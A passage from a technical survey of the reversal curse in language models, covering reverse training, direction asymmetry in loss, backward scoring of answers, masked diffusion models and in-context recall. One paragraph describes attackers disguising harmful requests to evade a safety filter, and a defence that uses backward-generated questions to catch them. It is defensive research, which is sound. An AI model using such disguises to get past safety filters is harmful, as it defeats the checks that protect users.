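| Reversed, mostly by word | 10.4% | 3.8% | 47.6% |
| Reversed in random segments | 6.6% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

For the model trained on text reversed "mostly by word", only 5% of the reversed text kept names intact, because running a name detector over a trillion tokens takes a lot of compute. Even so, the model correctly identified the child more than twice as often as either ordinary model. All the scores are low, which is unsurprising for small models without fine-tuning.

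Reverse training slightly reduces general ability when compute is the limit. The random-segment model scored 0.6 points below the ordinary model that used the same compute on fresh text. When text is the limit, reverse training looks better, with a gain of 1.3 points over the ordinary model trained on the same text. But that ordinary model also had half as much training. A fairer comparison would have trained it on its text twice in the normal order, and neither baseline was trained that way.

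### Whether one direction is easier

Reverse training assumes that a model can learn backward text about as well as forward text. In the purely theoretical paper *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues that the training loss does not depend on reading order. The central theorem is that, for any network and any text, a matching network has exactly the same loss on the reversed text. The theorem assumes that the tokenizer cuts reversed text in the same places and that the network's position numbering can be flipped.

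The theorem does not show that a left-to-right network would do equally well on reversed text, because its proof reverses both the text and the network's mask, the rule that stops a network from looking ahead. With both reversed, the network reads the original text in its original order, so its loss must stay the same.

A better argument is that the chain rule works in either direction, so a perfect model would have the same total loss both ways. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trace this point to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1951. They illustrate it with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, each written with a two-digit answer. The table shows a perfect model's loss on each digit of 3 × 4 = 12.

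| Digit | Reading forwards | Reading backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Total | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Reading forwards, the model has a 1/9 chance of guessing each factor correctly, and can then predict the product with certainty. Reading backwards, it starts with the final 2, which ends 12 of the 81 products, and its uncertainty is spread over three digits. The total loss is the same in both directions, although the loss on each digit differs.

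Real models come close to this equality but don't reach it. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in reading direction. For models with 405 million parameters, the loss on English was 2.880 forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%, so the forward model gave the correct token about 2% more probability on average. For French, the gap in loss was 2.65%. The forward model had the lower loss in all eleven languages they tried, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the model and the length of text it could read at once. A tokenizer built from reversed text gave the same result, so the gap was not a side effect of the tokenizer.

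Larger models show similar gaps. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that right-to-left models with 2 and 8 billion parameters had losses 2.1% to 2.4% higher than left-to-right models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports a consistent disadvantage for small models trained backwards on neuroscience papers, although they did about as well as forward models on a neuroscience test.

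The gap between the two directions also varies from text to text. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter network on text in both directions. Its two loss curves nearly coincided, and more than half of the texts had a lower loss backwards. Books and academic papers favoured the backward direction more than web pages did, while a repetitive software manual was easier to predict forwards. These results don't necessarily conflict with a small overall gap, because a 1% difference between two plotted curves would be hard to see.

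Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because some calculations are much harder to undo than to do. They trained a model on products of two prime numbers. When it worked forwards, it learned to multiply, though imperfectly. When it worked backwards, it had to find the factors from the product, and it extracted less than one bit of information about the larger factor. Ordinary prose may contain many milder cases, in which later words follow from earlier ones by a simple rule whose inverse is complicated. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet isolated it in natural text.

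### Equal totals, different facts

A gap of one or two percent is compatible with a reversal curse that takes accuracy from nearly 100% to zero, because the gap compares loss over a whole text, while the curse concerns recall in one direction. Suppose a training text consists of thirty invented directors, each followed by the title of her film. A forward model can only guess each name, for a loss of about 3.4 (the natural logarithm of 30), but it can learn to predict the title that follows with a loss near zero. A backward model has a loss of about 3.4 on the title and near zero on the name, so the two models have about the same total loss.

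Both models have the same total loss, so comparing their losses would not show that they have learned different things. The forward model can go from the director to the film, and the backward model from the film to the director. The reversal curse comes from training in one direction alone. Sahasrabudhe traces part of it to the symmetry of the loss, but that symmetry only means that either direction would do equally well for whole texts.

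By the same reasoning, a model trained only from right to left should also have a reversal curse, and fail on the forward questions that an ordinary model can answer. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained such models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and claim that these models naturally resolve the reversal curse. Their evidence is one example, in which the model supplied "J.K. Rowling" before "is the author of Harry Potter". Many texts give that fact in both orders, and one success in the direction the model was trained on doesn't show that it can also answer forward questions.

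The 7-billion-parameter backward model did worse at general factual recall than a forward model trained on the same text. It answered 39.1% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, against 57.3% for the forward model. Part of the gap may come from the prompt format. The backward model received a reversed question and had to produce a reversed answer, so in normal reading order the answer came before the question, and little text is written in that order.

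### Scoring an option by how well it predicts the question

Backward models may be more useful for evaluating answers than for writing them. On a multiple-choice test, the usual method gives a forward model the question $q$, computes the log-probability of each option $a$, and divides by the option's length. Zhang and colleagues used their right-to-left models to do the opposite. Bayes' rule connects the two:

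$$\log p(a \mid q) = \log p(q \mid a) + \log p(a) - \log p(q)$$

The last term is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. The term $\log p(a)$ reflects how common the option's wording is. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by leaving out this term too and choosing the option that made the question most probable. The table gives the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter models.

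| Test | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| OpenbookQA | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| LogiQA | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| MMLU | 38.9% | 37.1% |
| ARC | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| HellaSwag | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Average of all eleven tests | 48.6% | 43.8% |

The right-to-left model did better on the first four tests and worse on the other seven, some by a wide margin. Right-to-left models also did better on the same four tests when they were smaller and when they were trained on a different dataset, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

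One explanation from Zhang and colleagues is that synonyms split the probability of a correct answer. Suppose the question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and a forward model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. "Dog" and "puppy" total 0.6, but "puppy" isn't an option, so "cat" scores highest. If the probability of "Who barks?" is 0.9 given "dog" and 0.4 given "cat", a backward model scores "dog" higher.

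This advantage comes from the scoring rule, and an ordinary model could have it too. By the formula above, subtracting $\log p(a)$ from a forward model's $\log p(a \mid q)$ gives the same ranking as $\log p(q \mid a)$. The table doesn't include a forward model scored this way. Zhang and colleagues also tested their 2-billion-parameter right-to-left model with $\log p(a)$ left in and a correction for length. It then tied with the forward model on TruthfulQA and fell behind on OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that much of the gain came from the scoring rule rather than the direction of training.

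Their preferred explanation is that a model does better in the direction that leaves less uncertainty. They tested it by training models only on multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. Two factors have only one product, but several pairs of factors can give the same product. When the factors came first, the left-to-right model chose the right product from four options 99.8% of the time, and the right-to-left model did so 59.7% of the time. When the product came first, the right-to-left model scored 100% and the left-to-right model 97.8%.

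But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Even when the right-to-left model was also given one of the factors, which left only one possible value for the other, its accuracy rose only to 60.9%. Division seems to be harder for the network to learn than multiplication, as expected from Papadopoulos and colleagues' account. On the real tests, Zhang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from short samples of generated text. Two of the four tests on which the right-to-left models did better, OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA, did not fit the pattern.

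### Scoring an answer or a document

To separate the effects of the scoring rule and the direction of training, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, compared a backward model with a forward model of the same design. They also prompted the forward model to score the question given the answer.

In the first test, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers to each of 805 questions. Each scorer picked one answer per question, and GPT-4 judged it against an answer GPT-4 had written. In the second, the scorer had to find the sentence in a news article that supported a given line of the article's summary. In the third, it had to find medical documents that matched a search request. The "query" in the table is the question, the summary line or the search request. Higher numbers are better in every column.

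| Model | What it scores | Answers that beat GPT-4's | Match with the summary line | Document ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Answer or source, given the query | 24.3% | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| Forward | Query, given the answer or source | 29.2% | 45.0 | 48.1 |
| Backward | Query, given the answer or source | 32.4% | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| Backward | Answer or source, given the query | not reported | 7.6 | 4.0 |

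Most of the improvement comes from scoring the query, which an ordinary forward model can also do. Scoring the query compares all candidates on the same words, whereas scoring the document gives a low probability to one full of rare medical terms, however relevant it is. Backward training helps further in two of the three tests but hurts in the medical search. Its benefit for choosing answers also depends on which model wrote them. With answers from the larger of two Mixtral models, the forward model scoring the question did as well as the backward one (32.0% against 31.8%).

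Scoring with Gemini's own probabilities reached 27.1%, a stronger baseline than the separate forward model, so the backward model's gain over self-scoring was 5.4 points. The article and document tests included the source in the context, so these results do not show that a backward model recalls more facts from its weights.

Yerram and colleagues also used the backward model to write questions. Attackers can disguise a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it, but the response may still reveal what they wanted. The backward model takes the response and writes several questions that could have led to it, and the filter checks those questions. On attacks that had all passed a filter based on GPT-3.5, this method reduced the share missed to 53% at the most sensitive setting. The method blocked none of the harmless questions chosen to be hard to classify, and 8% of the easy ones. A forward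 model prompted to do the same missed only 36% of the attacks but blocked 17% of the hard harmless questions.

For mathematics, Yin and colleagues combined both directions. A forward model wrote 64 solutions $y$ to a problem $x$, and they picked the one with the highest value of

$$p_{\text{forward}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{backward}}(x \mid y)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backward score. With a 7-billion-parameter model called QwenMath, this raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 78.0% to 80.8%, compared with always taking the most probable next token. On the 2024 AIME competition it rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems out of thirty. It also requires 64 extra passes through the backward model for each problem. Yin and colleagues did not report what happens if the forward score alone picks among the 64 solutions, so it's unclear how much the backward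 score adds.

Yerram and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, backward scoring can remove the errors a forward model makes when it confuses similar questions with very different answers. For example, a forward model might answer "Vienna" when asked for the capital of Australia. A backward model that starts from "Vienna" gives a high probability to a question about Austria and none to one about Australia, so backward scoring rules out the mistake. The proof assumes that the backward model has learned the fact in the direction from answer to question.

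The two models could complement each other when the training text gives a fact in only one order. From "The capital of Austria is Vienna", a forward model learns to go from Austria to Vienna, and a backward model learns to go from Vienna to Austria. The backward model could then do the reverse check that the forward model can't. But if the text says only "Vienna is the capital of Austria", each model learns the opposite direction, so the forward model can't answer the question about Austria and the backward model can't check the answer. Neither group tested its scorer on invented facts, for which the order in training is known.

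## Masked and diffusion models that predict words from both sides

Masked training can teach one model both directions of a fact. A program replaces some of the tokens in a text with blanks, and the model has to fill them in from the words on either side. If the blank covers the name in "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*", the model has to predict the director from the film.

Google's BERT, from 2018, made masked training popular. It hid a fixed 15% of the tokens, which prepared it to analyse text but not to write it, because training never gave it a text that was mostly blank. Masked diffusion models vary the share. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, a program picks a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with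 probability $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, masking rates and choices of hidden tokens. A higher rate puts more terms in the sum, and dividing by $t$ compensates for this.

To answer a question, LLaDA starts with the question followed by a row of blanks. It predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and turns the rest back into blanks. It repeats this until no blanks are left, so it may choose the last word of an answer before the first.

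Diffusion models can now match some autoregressive models of similar size. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to LLaDA on 12 trillion tokens. It averaged 63.9% on eight standard tests, against 63.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from 2024. After both models had been trained to follow instructions, the diffusion model scored ten points lower on a similar set of tests. The researchers attributed this gap mainly to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had received and their model had not. They did not test their model for the reversal curse.

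### The same model with two training objectives

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the training objective matters by changing it within one model. They used GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks, where the model reads the text on both sides of a gap and then writes the missing words in order. They fine-tuned GLM on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, always putting the name before the description.

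Llama normally uses only earlier words to predict a token. BICO, a fine-tuning method, hides 15% of the tokens and lets Llama use the words on both sides to predict them. Because Llama has never had to handle the positions of later words, BICO treats a word three places ahead, for example, as if it were three places behind. Half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Asked for the description (forward) | Asked for the name (reverse) |
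|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM 2B | Blank-filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM 10B | Blank-filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama 13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

Some reverse scores are higher than the forward ones because names are easier to match exactly. During the test, the BICO models processed text from left to right like any other Llama model, so the gain came from training.

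Outside this dataset the gains were small. On school mathematics problems rewritten to give the answer and leave out one of the quantities, BICO raised Llama's accuracy from 5.3% to 6.5%. Llama was also trained on a hundred Chinese phrases with their English translations, then tested on translating from English to Chinese. It scored 51% before fine-tuning, 63% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69% after BICO.

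Both blank-filling methods failed when the training text put the description first and the question gave the name. BICO made the correct description more probable, but rarely enough for the model to write it. Lv and colleagues suspect that the models had learned in pretraining that one person fits many descriptions. The length of the descriptions may also be a cause. Golovneva and colleagues' reverse training failed on descriptions too, until the segments were long enough to keep each description whole, and hiding 15% of tokens at random almost never covers a whole description.

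### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, turned the point about length into a general account. The chain rule works in any of the $D!$ orders of a text's $D$ tokens, and a consistent model would get the same product from all of them. A model has the factorization curse if the product for some order $\sigma$ differs from the product for the order used in training, $\sigma_0$:

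$$\prod_{t} p(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_{t} p(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

Here $x_{\sigma(<t)}$ stands for the tokens that come before the $t$-th token in the order $\sigma$. In the reversal curse, the second order runs from the description to the name.

Masked training at a rate drawn evenly from 0 to 1 averages over all the orders. For a text with only two tokens, A and B, the quantity it tries to raise is

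$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log p(A) + \log p(B \mid A)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log p(B) + \log p(A \mid B)\bigr]$$

Left-to-right training lacks the last term, which the reverse question needs.

A fixed masking rate works less well for long names. Hiding 15% of tokens at random hides all of a five-token name only about once in 13,000 tries. The rest of the time, the visible part of the name gives the answer away. Drawing the rate evenly between 0 and 1 hides the whole name one time in six.

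Kitouni and colleagues compared the objectives on three kinds of data. The first was arbitrary pairs of token sequences, adapted from Golovneva and colleagues. The second was 10,000 invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, where the backward task is to give a person's full name from their birth date. The third, WikiReversal, consists of Wikipedia passages with questions about two entities in each passage.

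| Test | Next token | Next token, with reversed copies | Masking at a fixed rate | Masking at a random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, forward | 100% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Pairs, backward | 0% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Biographies, forward | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Biographies, backward | 0% | 0% | 8% | 68% |
| Wikipedia, forward | 14% | not reported | 3.4% | 11% |
| Wikipedia, backward | 4.3% | not reported | 2.7% | 7.9% |

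Training on reversed copies didn't help because the copies reversed the order of all tokens, including those inside names. Fixed-rate masking did poorly in both directions, so its weakness here is in writing whole answers. BICO also used a fixed masking rate but did much better, perhaps because Llama could already write and half of the training steps were ordinary.

The 68% is the most impressive result. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, and those that Golovneva and colleagues trained on reversed text, could almost never name a person from the birth date alone, although they had ten times as many people to tell apart. If the smaller group's birth dates came from the same range of 67,200, some people would share a birth date, and even a perfect model could score only about 93%.

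Forward accuracy on the biographies reached 100% early in training, while backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 steps. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that backward learning is slow because the right combination of hidden and visible tokens rarely comes up. With a five-token name, a five-token clue and a masking rate drawn at random, all of the name and none of the clue is hidden about once in 2,800 tries.

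A model that learns both directions might also reverse facts that should not be reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob". One test used models trained on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, and asked them what comes before B and what comes after it. A model that treats every relation as symmetric can't tell A from C. Training with random-rate masking produced no such mistakes. An autoregressive model trained on copies with the entities swapped picked the wrong neighbour 44% of the time, but stopped doing so once special tokens marked the swapped copies.

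Masked training brings a small gain on Wikipedia text, but all the scores are low. A fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 21% forwards and 5.2% backwards, and its backwards score was about the same before fine-tuning. The masked model did far better when training could include the opposite question about the same fact. For example, after learning who was born in Laurino, it might have to say where that person was born. It scored 66% forwards and 46% backwards in this setting, compared with 28% and 6.2% for next-token training.

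### LLaDA on poems and families

The poem test in the LLaDA paper uses 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, the models have to supply the next line or the previous one, with no extra training.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that LLaDA breaks the reversal curse. Its scores for giving the next and previous lines of a poem are close, but mostly because it is much worse than the other models at giving the next line. It gave the correct previous line for 22 more of the 496 poems than Qwen2.5 did, and some of that lead could be luck. The models also learned from different texts, so the test can't show how much of the difference is due to masking.

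He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, reached the opposite conclusion about LLaDA. They continued the model's pretraining on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", then trained it to answer one question, "Who is A's parent?" They repeated this with companies and their chief executives, and tested each model on four questions.

| Question | Parents | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, as in training | 92.0% | 83.7% |
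| Forward, reworded | 24.5% | 77.8% |
| Reverse ("Whose parent is B?", "What is B CEO of?") | 24.9% | 0.4% |
| Reverse ("Who is B's child?", "What is B's company?") | 46.7% | 0.3% |

The results for parents are weak evidence about the effect of direction, because the reworded forward question, "Whose child is A?", was as hard for LLaDA as one reverse question and harder than the other. The results for chief executives are clearer, because rewording the question lowered accuracy only slightly, while reversing it lowered accuracy almost to zero.

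The training procedure may be partly responsible. LLaDA was trained on the statements for three passes, in which any token could be hidden, but on the questions for fifty passes, in which only the answer was hidden. Most of its training was therefore in one direction, even though the model can predict in both.

Many wrong answers were copies of the name in the question, the same error Ma and colleagues saw in their identity-bridge experiment. About 27% were damaged versions of the right name, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn. He and colleagues therefore hid names only as whole units, and added 200 facts in reversed form and 200 exercises on inverse relations. This raised the score on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%. The 200 reversed facts were 13% of the 1,513 in training, so a three-point gain is no evidence that the model learned to reverse the rest.

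They did not train an autoregressive model for comparison. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds, two diffusion models and three autoregressive ones, on facts stated in one order. One of the diffusion models was Dream, which its developers made by converting the autoregressive model Qwen2.5. The table gives the models' accuracy on the reverse questions. T-REx is a set of facts about entities and their relations.

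| Training facts | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Child, then parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| T-REx | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The two groups got similar results for LLaDA. After training on facts that named the child first, the model identified the child from the parent 43.7% of the time in one study and up to 46.7% in the other. He and colleagues consider this a failure because the forward score was 92%, while Jeon and colleagues see a large improvement over autoregressive models, which scored 1% to 7%. In these tests, masked diffusion training made the reversal curse much weaker but did not remove it.

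Qwen3.5 was included as a model designed for reasoning, but its answers were limited to 32 tokens, so its low scores don't show what it could do if it wrote out its reasoning first.

### From "____ is B" to "B is ____"

The usual explanation for the advantage is that masked training teaches a model to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the model can answer the reverse question. When training hides "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model learns to fill a blank before "Bob", but in "Bob's wife is ____" the blank comes after "Bob". Because these inputs differ, a network could learn one without the other. Kitouni and colleagues had assumed that such differences would not matter much.

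To show why learning can carry over, Jeon and colleagues analysed a one-layer masked network with a table of scores like the one in Zhu and colleagues' proof, where $Y(\text{Bob} \to \text{Alice})$ is the score that reading Bob gives to Alice. The network doesn't use this score at full strength. It multiplies the scores from each position $k$ by an attention weight $\alpha_k$, which sets how much the blank draws on that position, and adds up the results:

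$$\text{score}(\text{Alice}) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, Y(x_k \to \text{Alice})$$

The weights add up to 1. Suppose the stored score from Bob to Alice is 4, and Bob's weight at the blank is 0.5 when the blank comes before Bob and 0.3 when it comes after. Bob then adds 2 to Alice's score in the trained order and 1.2 in the reverse order. If training raises the stored score to 6, these contributions rise to 3 and 1.8, so Alice's score also goes up on the reverse question, which the model has never trained on.

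This works only if the stored score is the same wherever Bob appears. It can be in most current language models, because they use relative positions to calculate the attention weights but leave them out of the vectors that carry each word's content. Older designs such as BERT add a vector for the absolute position to each word at the start, so Bob can provide different evidence in first place than in fourth.

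The proof then considers one training step. If Bob is visible and the correct answer for the blank is Alice, a step of size $\eta$ raises the score $Y(\text{Bob} \to \text{Alice})$ by at least $\eta\,\alpha\,(1 - p(\text{Alice}))$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight on Bob. The step also lowers the scores from Bob to every other answer. In an autoregressive network, training on the same sentence raises only the score from Alice to Bob.

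The blank in the reverse question must also give Bob enough attention. The answer depends on how the network represents position. With a method called ALiBi, the attention score is a part that depends on the words plus a fixed amount that depends on the distance. Reversing the order changes only the fixed amount, so the scores in the two orders are perfectly correlated. The more common method, RoPE, rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on the distance, which can change the match between them. For RoPE, Jeon and colleagues prove that the average correlation is at least

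$$\frac{1}{D}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,R(2\Delta)$$

where $D$ is the number of components in each vector, $\Delta$ is the distance between Bob and the blank, and $R$ is the rotation. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. With the usual settings, this bound stays above 0.33 for distances up to 50 tokens. The proof assumes that the vectors vary in a particular way, which the researchers call an idealisation and have not established for real models. A positive correlation also doesn't guarantee much attention, because other words in the prompt compete for it.

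The last step combines the two parts. Let $p_{\text{fwd}}$ and $p_{\text{rev}}$ be the lists of probabilities that the network gives to all possible answers in the two orders, and let $e_A$ be the ideal list, with 1 for Alice and 0 for everyone else. The gradients of the two losses with respect to Bob's column of the table have the inner product

$$\alpha_{\text{fwd}}\,\alpha_{\text{rev}}\,\bigl\langle p_{\text{fwd}} - e_A,\; p_{\text{rev}} - e_A \bigr\rangle > 0$$

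In both lists of differences, the entry for Alice is negative and all the others are positive, so every product in the sum is positive. A small step that improves the prediction in the trained order therefore also improves it in the reverse order. The theorem covers only the weights in Bob's column, and it can't be used to predict how accurate the model will become.

### Tests of the explanation

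Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer networks on strings that contained a lowercase letter, its capital and some zeros. The lowercase letter always came first, as in "d0D". They then tested the networks by hiding the lowercase letter and putting the blank after the capital.

| Network | Trained order, 10 symbols | Reverse, 10 symbols | Trained order, 20 symbols | Reverse, 20 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
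| Autoregressive | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked, absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The three masked networks had the same objective and data and differed only in how they represented position, so the objective alone doesn't explain the differences in their scores. Their ranking matches the theory, which makes this the best evidence for it. ALiBi's near-perfect score doesn't make it the best choice for language, because the order of the letters in these strings doesn't matter, whereas a model of English has to distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice".

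The evidence from large models is less direct. As the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA on data about families, the attention scores in the two orders were positively correlated, the gradients for the two orders pointed in broadly similar directions, and the probability of the right answer to the reverse question rose steadily. Dream showed the same pattern more weakly, perhaps because it began as an autoregressive model.

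These measurements fit the theory, but some of them also fit a simpler explanation. Training on Alice's name can make it more probable everywhere, as Grosse and colleagues found with their invented president, and this alone would align the gradients and raise the probability on reverse questions. The simpler explanation can't account for how often LLaDA picks the right person. But nobody has run the equivalent of the one-layer test on a large diffusion model by changing its position method and measuring the effect on reversal.

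The theory explains how a link from Bob to Alice remains usable when the order changes, but it doesn't cover meaning, such as how a model learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband".

### One stored fact or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse to see whether they stored each fact once or separately for each direction. They compared two kinds of masking. The first was BERT-style masking, in which the model sees the words on both sides of a masked word. The second gave an ordinary left-to-right model each fact twice, first with some words masked and then in full, and calculated the loss only on the full copy. When the model predicts "Daphne Barrington" in the full copy, it has already read the title of her film in the masked one.

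One test used artificial symbols and small networks trained from scratch. The others used fine-tuned versions of BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The nonsense facts were comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

| Facts | BERT-style masking | Masked copy, then full copy | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
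| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on all three tests. The models had more help in these tests than in Jeon and colleagues', because many of the other facts in training appeared in both directions. The gap between the two masking methods is hard to interpret in the last two rows because BERT and Gemma differ in much more than the masking.

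The last column gives the result when the program could hide the relation and the second entity but never the first entity. The models still read the whole sentence, and BERT could still use words on both sides, but they never answered a reverse question correctly. A model that reads in both directions therefore still needs training in predicting the first entity.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the networks' patterns of internal activity on a forward question and on its reverse. If the model stored one fact that served both directions, the two patterns should have been closer to each other than to the patterns for unrelated facts. They were far apart under both methods.

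The researchers also tested whether a fixed step leads from any fact to its reverse. They subtracted the pattern for the reverse from the pattern for the fact, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. For models trained with masked copies, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For models trained with BERT-style masking, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though such a simple classifier would miss a more complicated rule connecting them.

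This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' shared storage because the two studies compare different things. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare getting from Alice to Bob with getting from Bob to Alice. Jeon and colleagues' table also has separate numbers for these, $Y(\text{Alice} \to \text{Bob})$ and $Y(\text{Bob} \to \text{Alice})$, and masked training raises each number when it hides the name its arrow points to. The two word orders share the number from Bob to Alice, which is used to complete both "____'s husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is ____". The theory also predicts the zeros in the last column, because a program that never hides Alice never trains the link from Bob to Alice.

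The models also differ. BERT uses absolute positions, which the theory of shared storage excludes, and Gemma reads from left to right. One result, however, does not fit the theory well. With artificial symbols, hiding only the first entity should have been enough to train the link, but the BERT-style network succeeded reliably only when the program sometimes hid the second entity too. Neither group explains this.

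Measuring LLaDA's internal activity on a blank before "Bob" and on a blank after it would test the theory of shared storage more directly. Edits to diffusion models that change a fact in one direction but not the other already suggest that the two directions are stored separately.

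## When the fact is in the prompt: context, retrieval and current models

A left-to-right model can also answer a reverse question if the fact is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with their invented celebrities. Each prompt gave three worked examples, then stated one fact and asked for it in the other order. The models with 175, 6.7 and 1.3 billion parameters answered every question correctly, although the largest had scored almost zero on reversals after fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored 100% when the statement put the name first and 96.67% when it put the description first.

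So even a small model could reverse a sentence in its prompt. But the test was easy, because the prompt contained only one fact besides the worked examples, and a model could pass by copying the other half of the sentence.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the test harder by putting the entire celebrity dataset in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also fine-tuned the same model on that dataset. To score a reversal, they gave the model a description and compared the probability it assigned to the right name with the probabilities of three other names, so guessing would score 25%.

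With the dataset in the prompt, the model got nearly all the reversals right. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below chance. The fine-tuning data also included celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model preferred those names whatever the description.

The researchers then had a language model write inferences from the training text and added them to the fine-tuning data. One prompt gave the example that "trillips are taller than zax" implies "zax are shorter than trillips". Another showed the model the whole dataset and asked what followed from a single document. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt.

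This result fits the finding that a model has to train on predicting the first entity, because the added inferences include sentences where that entity comes last. Golovneva and colleagues used a program to reverse the text, but a language model can write the reversal in normal English and change "taller" to "shorter" where the meaning requires it. The drawback is that all these inferences have to be generated before anyone knows which ones a later question will need.

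Results also improved when Lampinen and colleagues split the enlarged documents into single sentences. If a document states a fact several times, a model can predict the later statements from the earlier ones, and so learns less from them. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies probably had the same problem when they repeated the person's name in every sentence.

Having the facts in the prompt does not guarantee a correct reversal. In one test, the model read comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite claim. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Accuracy on the celebrities also dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, so a long prompt seems harder for a model to use when it contains many unfamiliar words.

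Fine-tuning alone also did better than chance on some reversals, in a dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects modelled on real ones but with invented words. Facts in such a structure support one another. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely by association. Many real facts have this kind of support, so a model may answer a reverse question about the world correctly without inferring the answer from the forward statement.

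### Fetching the training sentence

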